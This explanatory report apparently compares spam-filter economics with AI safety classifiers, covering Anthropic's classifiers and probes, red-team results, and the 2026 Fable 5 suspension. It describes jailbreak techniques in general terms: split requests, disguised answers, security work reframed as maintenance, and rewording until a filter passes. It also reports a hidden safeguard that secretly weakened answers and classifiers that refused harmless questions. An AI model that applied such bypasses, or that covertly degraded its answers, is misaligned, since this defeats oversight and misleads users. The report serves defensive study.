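| How the spammer gets computers | Cost per computer per day | Puzzle that would cancel the income |
|---|---|---|
| Buys them | $1 | 0.7 seconds |
| Rents hijacked ones at $3 a month | 10 cents | 7 seconds |
| Hijacks them | Almost nothing | No puzzle would |

Most honest senders could have tolerated a 7-second puzzle, which would still allow about 12,000 messages a day. But a puzzle only limits how much a spammer with his own botnet can send. With a 43-second puzzle, a spammer who controlled a million computers could still send 2 billion messages a day and earn about $16,000 from them at the Storm campaign's rate. He would send far fewer messages than before, but the business would remain profitable.

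Storm also hijacked new computers by sending fake electronic postcards that invited people to download a program. When the researchers replaced the program with a harmless one, 541 people ran it after about 124 million messages, or one person for roughly every 230,000 messages. Per message, Storm was about 50 times as effective at recruiting computers as at selling drugs.

Postage might also have made each message more valuable to spammers. Storm earned only $8 per million messages because so few of them reached anyone. If recipients had let stamped mail past their filters, as some proposals intended, the same advertisement would have reached many more people. Goodman and Rounthwaite had warned that spam sent from a trusted provider would be especially valuable for the same reason. The $8 figure therefore reflects what spam was worth with filters in place, and a system that replaced filters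 with stamps would have needed a higher charge.

### Banks and card networks

Spammers who sold drugs, watches or software also had to get paid. According to a column published by USENIX, an association for computing professionals, they were paid through credit card processing, but outsiders could not see how the spammers' e-mails, card accounts and identities were connected.

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced these connections in *Click Trajectories* (2011). They collected spam for three months, followed its links, and identified the domains and hosting companies behind the shops. They also placed more than 100 orders. A card payment goes from the customer's bank, through a network such as Visa, to the bank that holds the seller's merchant account, so the researchers could use their orders to identify which banks were working for the spammers.

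A few banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, replica goods and software advertised in the spam. The spammers used many more domains and servers, which were much easier to replace than banks. Anyone can register a new domain in minutes, but a seller of counterfeit drugs has to find a bank that will accept the business and open an account there. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that banks in the customers' countries could refuse to pay the banks that served spammers.

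In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues followed sellers of counterfeit drugs and software for two years to study what happened when companies put pressure on the payment system. A company whose brand the sellers were copying could order a product, find out which bank had taken the payment, and complain to the card network. The network could then press the bank, which could close the seller's account.

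When brand owners kept making these complaints, sellers had to keep finding new accounts, and some struggled to accept cards at all. Sellers adapted by examining orders more carefully and rejecting customers who might be making test purchases. Unlike disguising a word in spam, rejecting suspicious customers is likely to lose a seller some real ones too.

Closing merchant accounts only affects spam that sells things by card, so it would not have stopped pump-and-dump schemes or phishing. It also requires someone to keep placing orders and complaining, which a brand owner has a commercial reason to do. But unlike filtering, it works regardless of what the message says or which computer sends it.

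### The McColo shutdown

Defenders also tried to shut down the servers that spammers depended on. When the hosting company McColo went offline in November 2008, spam fell by about three quarters, but the drop did not last.

The computers in the botnets that spammers had controlled from McColo were still infected and had only lost contact with the servers that gave them orders. If the usual servers disappeared, computers in Srizbi, one of the largest botnets, would look for instructions at a changing series of new domain names. The security company FireEye worked out the names and registered them first, but gave up after about two weeks because of the cost. Srizbi's operators then registered the next names and regained control.

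By March 2009, about four months after the shutdown, Google's figures showed spam back at its earlier level. Slashdot's *Google Says Spam Volumes On the Rise* reports the view that shutting down such companies had worked only briefly. Spammers could move to another hosting company and keep using many of the same hijacked computers.

More frequent shutdowns might still hurt spammers. The Storm study found that about 10% of visitors clicked on a link between a week and a month after Storm sent the message, so a shop that stayed online for only a few days would lose some of its customers. However, most people clicked within the first 24 hours, so spammers could make most of their sales before anyone took the site down.

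### Anti-spam law

The main US law against spam, the CAN-SPAM Act, took effect in January 2004. It allowed unsolicited advertising but required companies to identify themselves honestly, include a postal address, and stop sending mail to people who opted out. This gave legitimate marketers clear rules, but had little visible effect on the amount of spam. The filtering company Brightmail estimated that spam made up 56% of e-mail around the time the Act took effect (cited by Liu and Camp) and 65% in June 2004 (cited by Laurie and Clayton). The share might have risen even faster without the law, but much of the worst spam was fraudulent and therefore already illegal. Spammers were also hard to trace, and Liu argued that a single country that tolerated them would be enough to prevent effective prosecution. Goodman and Rounthwaite describe how, even within the United States, staff at the internet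 provider Earthlink spent 20–30 hours a week pursuing one spammer, who used 343 stolen identities and sent almost a billion messages before they caught him.

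## Classifiers that screen AI conversations

Training a model to refuse forbidden requests does not stop a skilled jailbreaker. In early 2025 Anthropic tried about 10,000 jailbreak prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the model alone refused 14% of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the separate filters Anthropic built to catch the rest.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

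Like a word-based spam filter, these classifiers learn from labelled examples, but a language model writes most of the examples. Anthropic builds them in five steps:

1. Staff write a "constitution", a list in plain language of what to block and what to allow. For chemical weapons, the harmful list includes buying and purifying restricted chemicals, and the harmless list includes common medications and high-school chemistry.
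2. A model without refusal training writes questions in every category and answers them. Another model removes any refusals.
3. Software varies the examples by translating them, rewording them and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks.
4. Staff add a pool of harmless questions and answers, which Anthropic gets from contractors and not from its users' conversations.
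5. Anthropic trains two language models on all this, one to check what the user sends and one to check what Claude answers.

The allowed categories matter because many harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post about the paper, gives the example of recipes for mustard and for mustard gas.

Screening Claude's answers is harder than filtering mail, because the answers appear on the user's screen as the model writes them, whereas a mail filter can read a whole message before deciding. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if this score passes a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 0.5 and the first three scores are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the answer stops at the third token. Because one high score is enough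 to stop an answer, the later part of the training concentrates on the highest score so far.

### Tests of the first version

Anthropic first tested a prototype by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model compared each answer with what an unprotected model would have written, and an answer counted if it had at least half as much detail.

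In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with one jailbreak. Under a stricter standard that required as much detail as the unprotected model gave, the best participant got six answers with all their jailbreaks combined. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which was too much for practical use.

The programmer Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked only for universal jailbreaks, since a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues used a simple model to show why an attacker would need a universal jailbreak for a long project. If the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, the chance of getting ten in a row is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, which they probably aren't. More than 30 of the submitted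 jailbreaks worked on the easiest of the ten questions, but only four worked on the hardest. An attacker who already knows most of the process may also need only one answer.

A second version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of harmless categories. It cut the success rate of the 10,000 automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The refusal rate in a sample of 5,000 real conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

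Those jailbreaks came from a prepared list, so they couldn't be adapted to the defence. In February 2025 Anthropic opened a protected version of Claude to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it in total. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One of them used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal.

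The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service because Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough. Spammers testing Hotmail got equally fast feedback, but somebody trying to make a weapon would have to follow the instructions to find out whether they were right.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

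*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that Anthropic found in further testing. Some jailbreaks split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, much as spammers had broken up words with invisible comments. Others made Claude disguise its answer, and the output classifier did not receive the question, which would have explained the disguise.

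These tricks also made the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a set of difficult science questions, but only 49% under one jailbreak and 32% under another. Spammers had faced a similar problem when they distorted their pictures until customers could barely read them. But the gap between the two jailbreaks worried the researchers, because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that weakened the model less.

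Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the question and the answer together. It used 50% more computing power than the old pair of classifiers, so Anthropic next put a smaller classifier in front of it. The small one checked everything and passed about 10% of the traffic to the large one. It could be oversensitive because a false alarm at this stage led to a second check rather than a refusal.

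The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe. While a model processes text, it produces a long list of numbers for each token, called activations. A probe multiplies each number by a weight that it has learned, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability:

*p* = σ(*w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*)

Here the *a*'s are the activations, the *w*'s are the weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The maximum entropy spam filter of 2005 did essentially the same arithmetic with words. The probe can do much better, and adds almost no computation, because the model's activations already represent what the words mean in context. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a mid-sized model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

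A single odd token could still set off a false alarm, so Anthropic averages the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens. If the average is high enough, a separate classifier also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. The combination works better than either one alone because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with red teamers. In the table, a jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

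| Design | Computing cost | Traffic refused | Serious jailbreaks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The cost and refusal figures in the last row come from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of that traffic to the second stage, so the system refused fewer than one in a hundred of the exchanges the probe flagged. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added cost at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

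The saving in computing is large and well documented, but the gain in security is less certain because the numbers of jailbreaks are so small. If the final system had been as weak as the one before it, 198,000 attempts would have produced one or two serious jailbreaks, and the testers found one. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in about 1,700 hours of testing. Nobody in the reward program found one for the previous design either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

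Anthropic also reports that refusals of harmless requests fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% came from those roughly 19 conversations in the 2025 sample. In the table, which compares rates on the same kind of traffic, refusals fell by about a third.

### How this differs from staging in a mail filter

Mail providers also first run the checks that take little compute, starting with the sender's address. Microsoft's first check rejects most of the spam, while Anthropic's probe clears about 94.5% of the traffic and rejects nothing by itself. Each company uses the check that takes the least compute to handle its most common kind of traffic, which is spam at a mail server and harmless requests at an AI company.

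A sender check that is too strict loses legitimate mail, as the blacklists did, while a probe that is too strict only wastes some computing. A probe's more serious mistake is to be too lenient, because the jailbreaks it misses never reach the better classifier.

### Google's and OpenAI's classifiers

Google uses probes in Gemini, its main AI model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tests a version with two thresholds. The system accepts a request if the probe's score is very low, blocks it if the score is very high, and sends anything in between to a full language model. Gmail used two thresholds in the same way for domain reputations twenty years earlier.

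The language model had to judge only about 8% of the requests. In one comparison, the combination made fewer errors than the language model alone and cost about a fiftieth as much, though the margin of error was wide.

Google's probes had trouble with long texts. A probe that averages its scores over a whole document can miss one harmful paragraph in a long harmless text, just as three innocent words could outweigh two spam words in a naive Bayes filter. Kramár and colleagues designed a probe that keeps only the highest scores, so that harmless text does not dilute them.

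Google and Anthropic differ on how hard probes are to fool. Anthropic argues that an attacker can manipulate a model's answers much more easily than its internal activity. Kramár and colleagues at Google found that their methods did little to reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The two companies tested different things, since Google's probes screened only requests, and only for cyberattacks, which closely resemble ordinary security work. Still, Google's result is a reason not to rely on probes alone.

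OpenAI added a monitor for biological and chemical risks to its o3 and o4-mini models in 2025, according to CADE's *OpenAI deploys new safeguards for AI models to curb biothreat risks*. OpenAI also screens in two stages, but its first stage checks the topic. Cunningham and colleagues explain that a fast classifier detects whether a conversation is about biology, and a second one, which uses more compute, then checks for harm. Attackers probably find it harder to hide a conversation's subject than a bad intention. The drawback is that all biology homework also goes to the second stage.

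With GPT-5.6 in July 2026, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's activations and can stop an answer partway through. The security company NeuralTrust explains that the system pauses the text while another check determines whether to continue. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. Users whose harmless requests trigger the safeguards can retry them on a less capable model, an option similar to the fallback on Anthropic's Fable 5. For Astra, OpenAI worked on detecting misuse spread over several conversations.

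### An independent comparison of filters

Most research on jailbreaks had tested models without any filters around them. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models together with filters, and counted a jailbreak as successful only if the request passed an input filter, the model gave a harmful answer, and the answer passed an output filter. The study ran ten known attacks on seven models with six filters, using 417 harmful prompts and 417 harmless ones on matching topics.

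At least one filter caught nearly every kind of attack, but PromptGuard, one of the most successful filters, also flagged every harmless prompt. The table shows how the filters handled prompts without a jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
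| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| O3 | 99% | 14% |

Results from filters other than PromptGuard support the same conclusion. O3, an OpenAI reasoning model that the researchers used as a filter, let through at most 9% of the prompts in any combination of attack and model. But it cost about a cent per conversation, so checking 10 million conversations would cost nearly $100,000. LlamaGuard, a much cheaper filter from Meta, let through between 0% and 48%.

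The harmless prompts were deliberately difficult, such as a request for a history of bomb technology. The filters would flag a smaller share of ordinary conversations, so these error rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 0.05%. Most of the models were also years old when the study appeared.

A more serious limitation is that the attacks were not designed to get past filters. In the version published in July 2026, Xin and colleagues added a small experiment in which one attack kept revising its prompt until the answer also passed OpenAI's moderation service. This raised its success rate from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter. The average number of rounds rose from about two to between three and four.

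Xin and colleagues conclude that filters make jailbreaking take more effort, but in this experiment the extra effort was small. Lowd and Meek had a similar result in 2005, when an accurate spam filter failed against anyone who could test it and find the right nine words. The jailbreaking experiment used a small open-weight model and one of the weaker filters, though, and Anthropic's testers needed about 30 hours to find their one serious jailbreak in the final system.

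### Why most alarms are false

Most of what an accurate filter blocks can be harmless if harmful requests are rare. Suppose an AI company receives 10 million requests, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the harmless ones. The table compares this filter with an equally accurate one used on mail that is half spam.

| | AI requests | Mail |
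|---|---|---|
| Total | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Harmful requests or spam | 100 | 5,000,000 |
| Correctly blocked | 95 | 4,750,000 |
| Wrongly blocked | About 5,000 | 2,500 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 99.95% |

The general formula is another use of Bayes' theorem. If *r* is the base rate (the share of all traffic that is harmful), *d* is the share of harmful traffic that the filter catches, and *f* is its false positive rate, then

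*P*(harmful | blocked) = *dr* / [*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*)]

The base rate of 1 in 100,000 is an assumption, and the true rate depends on what the company forbids. OpenAI predicted that about 8.6 in 100,000 of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies would break its rules on harassment. This is a rate of bad replies, not bad requests, and help with weapons is presumably much rarer. But even if 1 request in 10,000 were harmful, only 16% of the blocks would be correct.

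For half of its blocks to be correct at the original base rate, the filter could wrongly block only about 1 in 105,000 harmless requests. Microsoft aims to wrongly block fewer than 1 in 250,000 legitimate emails. An AI filter that matched that rate would produce about 40 false alarms alongside its 95 correct blocks. Mail filters have an easier task, however, because few legitimate messages look as much like spam as a vaccine researcher's question can look like a weapon maker's.

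Five thousand false alarms in 10 million requests is one in 2,000, so most users would seldom see one, though chemists and biologists would see disproportionately many. A block would also be weak evidence against the user who triggered it, because about 98% of blocked requests would be innocent. The filter is still useful because it cuts 10 million requests to about 5,100 that contain nearly all the harmful ones, few enough for a slower program or a person to check.

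### Where the training examples come from

The low base rate also prevents AI companies from copying the way Hotmail trained its filter. Microsoft had volunteers label random samples of their own mail, which contained plenty of spam. On the assumption above, a random sample of 100,000 AI requests would contain one harmful example, and the person who sent it would have no reason to label it honestly.

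Synthetic examples solve this problem. They also let Anthropic cover a new danger before anyone attempts it, by adding a category to the constitution and generating new data. Attackers also cannot poison the examples just by sending misleading messages, as they could with a spam filter that retrained on incoming mail.

Microsoft learned from user reports what spammers were doing that week, but the requests a model invents to train a classifier may not resemble what people really ask. The classifier can then block harmless questions or miss attacks unlike any in its training data. Anthropic partly corrects for this by using WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, to set its thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues suggest training on data closer to real traffic and using automated attacks to generate better examples.

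## The suspension and repair of Claude Fable 5 in 2026

In June 2026, one reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, an AI model that had been on public sale for three days. Anthropic took it offline for everyone, trained a new classifier and brought it back on 1 July.

### The launch and the safety margin

Two months earlier, Anthropic had decided that a model called Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for public release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected companies so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released a successor to Glasswing partners as Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity safeguards, and to the public as Fable 5, the same model with strict classifiers. Requests that the classifiers flagged went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

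Anthropic reported that an outside reward programme had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, though the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short test. The company expected some narrower jailbreaks to work, so it set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this extra blocking a "safety margin" and says that Fable's was much larger than in any earlier launch.

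Suppose a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and every harmful request scores at least 70. A threshold of 70 would block them all, but a disguise that lowered scores by 10 points would get some of them through. With a threshold of 40, the same disguise would only help requests that had scored between 40 and 50, which are probably harmless. However, the lower threshold would also block innocent requests that score between 40 and 70.

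After the model's return, Anthropic published the four categories that its cybersecurity classifiers are supposed to distinguish.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by breaking in, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
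| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, studying past attacks | Allow, though the margin catches some |

Users noticed the margin immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that a journalist asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and was downgraded to the weaker model. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that security workers could not get the model to do basic defensive tasks and joked about it online. Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, found the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

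Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. This can't be compared with the 0.05% of traffic that its earlier classifiers refused, because a session can contain many requests and Fable's classifiers covered more subjects. Outside measurements also go out of date quickly. The protein question got a normal answer within days. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a test that used harmless academic questions, warns that the classifier can change even when the model doesn't.

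### The hidden safeguard

One of Fable 5's safeguards was invisible to users. It applied to requests for help with developing advanced language models, such as designing the chips or the systems that train them. Anthropic did not want to speed up other developers who might take fewer precautions. It also said it wanted to keep foreign adversaries from using Claude to catch up with the US (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

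When this safeguard detected such a request, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic made the answer worse. It could do this by altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's activations or making small changes to the model itself. Anthropic disclosed this in the model's 319-page system card, a document about its abilities and risks. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's estimate that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

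The protests began within hours. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that a model that secretly becomes less intelligent is "categorically misaligned". He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, calling the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for AI research while hindering everyone else.

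On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and programs that used the model directly would receive a reason for the refusal.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for choosing secrecy. The company said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it must be robust to attackers' probing. It could aim an invisible one at a narrower set of requests and release it sooner, with very few false positives. After the change, Anthropic warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

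Mail providers have faced the same choice. Google left its junk folder unsorted to avoid helping spammers who were testing the filter. Moussouris, a security specialist who thought Fable's filters far too sensitive, conceded in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that a refusal probably leaks information by itself. If an odd question about bees triggers the biology filter, a curious user learns that the subject may be worth pursuing.

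But secrecy gives limited protection against a determined attacker. A spammer could open a Hotmail account and check whether test messages reached the inbox. Someone who suspected that Fable 5 was giving weakened answers could ask it a question with a known answer, or ask another company's model the same question. Honest users had less reason to check, so they were more likely to rely on a weakened answer.

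A junk folder keeps the original message, so the recipient can recover it. Fable's hidden safeguard was closer to a mail provider that rewrites a message before delivering it, leaving no original to recover. Researchers measuring the model's abilities could have published wrong results without knowing why.

Secrecy also keeps the company from getting complaints, because users can't report false positives they can't see. For the same reason, outsiders couldn't check Anthropic's claim that there were very few. The visible version probably has more errors, but users can now report them.

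### The export controls

During this argument, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. They found a way to make the model identify flaws in software, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and that they referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies also called officials with concerns.

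The two sides disagree about what happened the next day. Officials told Axios that they spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company said the government called at 1 p.m., gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited only a national security threat. David Sacks, a presidential adviser, wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused".

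At 5:21 p.m. the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology, sent Anthropic a letter barring it from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export even if that person is in the United States, so the order also covered some of Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

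It was the first time the US government had used export controls to stop access to an AI model already in wide public use.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic argued that Amazon's researchers had reached only the safety margin. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaws they found as few, minor and already known. The company later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smallest, could also write the exploit code, which targeted a single flaw.

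Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report, broadly agreed. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explained that the researchers tested Fable 5 on software with known flaws and some new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but helped when they presented the work as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into test programs. She considered this kind of help the most valuable an AI model can give defenders, and did not count it as a bypass.

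Dozens of security professionals asked the government to lift the controls. Their letter shows they used other models for similar work every day. It is weaker evidence about Amazon's findings, because Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report.

As part of the government's case, an official told Axios that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, so a hole in Fable 5's safeguards mattered more than the same hole elsewhere. Sacks pointed out that Anthropic itself had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon", and he found it hard to see how a jailbreak that made it usable as one could be minor. *US Export Controls on Anthropic AI* (2026) contains his argument at length.

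Officials also had other worries. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* raises the possibility that China could copy the model through distillation. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, relays a report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nobody has published evidence for this, and Anthropic said the White House never raised it.

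We Got This Covered reports a White House official's statement that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings. That would confirm that the technique worked, which Anthropic did not dispute. The disagreement was over whether it gave attackers anything they couldn't get from other models, and Anthropic published the more specific evidence on this point. However, its first statement mentioned the discovery of flaws but not the exploit code. Anthropic classes writing exploits as high-risk dual use, so by its own rules it should have blocked at least one of Fable's answers, even if a weaker model could have written the same thing.

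The safety margin made this kind of dispute more likely. An outsider who sees a model refuse a request but answer a rephrased version has good reason to conclude that the safeguard has failed. Only the company knows whether the safeguard was meant to stop that request or blocked it only as a precaution.

Politics may also have influenced the decision. Anthropic was already in court with the administration over limits on military use of its models, and had upset officials by adding about 50 organisations to their approved list of Mythos users. Sacks denied that the order was connected to the earlier disputes. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepted that export limits on AI might sometimes be justified, questioned whether the decision was based on objective security concerns. Charlie Bullock, a legal researcher, thought the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not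 designed these powers for public AI services.

### The new classifier

Anthropic's engineers travelled to Washington for talks that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. The company then worked with the government on a new classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June after a Commerce Department review. Fable 5 returned the next day.

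The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the few answers that still get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. It also says government testers examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

An attacker can try more than once, however. If the classifier blocked exactly 99% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries would be

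1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice, repeated attempts would probably fail for the same reason, and the slower monitors might also detect them. More importantly, the 99% figure covers one technique that Anthropic knew about when it trained the classifier, so it does not measure how well the classifier would handle a new variation.

Anthropic admitted that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but did not say by how much. Without that number, the block rate is hard to judge, because a filter can catch every harmful request by blocking all requests, as PromptGuard did.

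Moussouris had predicted that Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic did block the reported technique, so she was wrong if that counts as a fix, but the change did make the model less useful to defenders. In July she complained that the new guardrails interfered with daily defensive work, and added that attackers could simply use other models. Most organisations that need help with security will never qualify for Mythos 5, so the weaker model is their only alternative when Fable's classifiers flag a request.

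Retraining a spam filter has a similar side effect. Spammers borrow words that are common in legitimate mail, and after retraining, those words do less to keep legitimate mail from being blocked. The Amazon researchers had made their request look like ordinary maintenance, so a classifier trained to stop such requests was likely to flag more ordinary maintenance too.

Hotmail learned of new spam from a daily supply of labelled mail, but Anthropic learned of this jailbreak from a single report by a friendly company. Anthropic has since tried to widen its sources. Researchers can submit suspected cybersecurity jailbreaks through a public reporting programme, and a new team will watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 for 30 days, including business customers' data, to look for new attacks and false positives.

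Hotmail could also keep delivering mail while it retrained its filter, even though some spam got through. Fable's users lost access to the model for almost three weeks over a jailbreak that no one has publicly shown to have harmed anyone. Anthropic warned that if governments applied this standard to every developer, new releases would more or less stop, since no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

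### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to decide how serious the Amazon technique was. Anthropic has therefore drafted a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Four criteria determine the level, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

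| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

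The assessor adds up the four scores to get a provisional level. People can then raise the level, for example if the jailbreak has revealed a dangerous new flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it. If capability gain scores zero, the assessment stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy it is to find and use.

Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. If somebody had jailbroken an AI model in December 2021 and made it find Log4Shell when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Doing the same today would produce no gain, because the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it.

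If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would also score zero for capability gain, despite being very easy to use. The scale therefore builds in the principle Anthropic defended in June, that a jailbreak should be judged by how much it adds to what attackers already have. That principle is reasonable, but the baseline rises as models improve, so an output that would have been alarming one year becomes informational the next because a rival's model can produce it too. A low score then means that fixing this one model would achieve little, but the output may still be dangerous.

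Using the scale also requires knowing what all the other available tools can do on the day of the assessment. A government and a company could still disagree about that, as they did in June, but both could test it.

### Narrower blocking and later models

Anthropic next worked on the false positives in biology. Fable 5 had launched with almost all biology questions blocked because the company's tests suggested that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmful and beneficial work in biology can look alike. Scientists have to grow a virus to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Anthropic thought waiting for a more precise classifier would delay the whole model by weeks or months.

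Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. The resulting August update cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gave no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much of the reduction came from a better classifier and how much from a more lenient threshold.

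The repair helped professional biologists much less than people with questions about their health. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which by August was Claude Opus 5. Anthropic plans to serve these biologists by vetting them individually.

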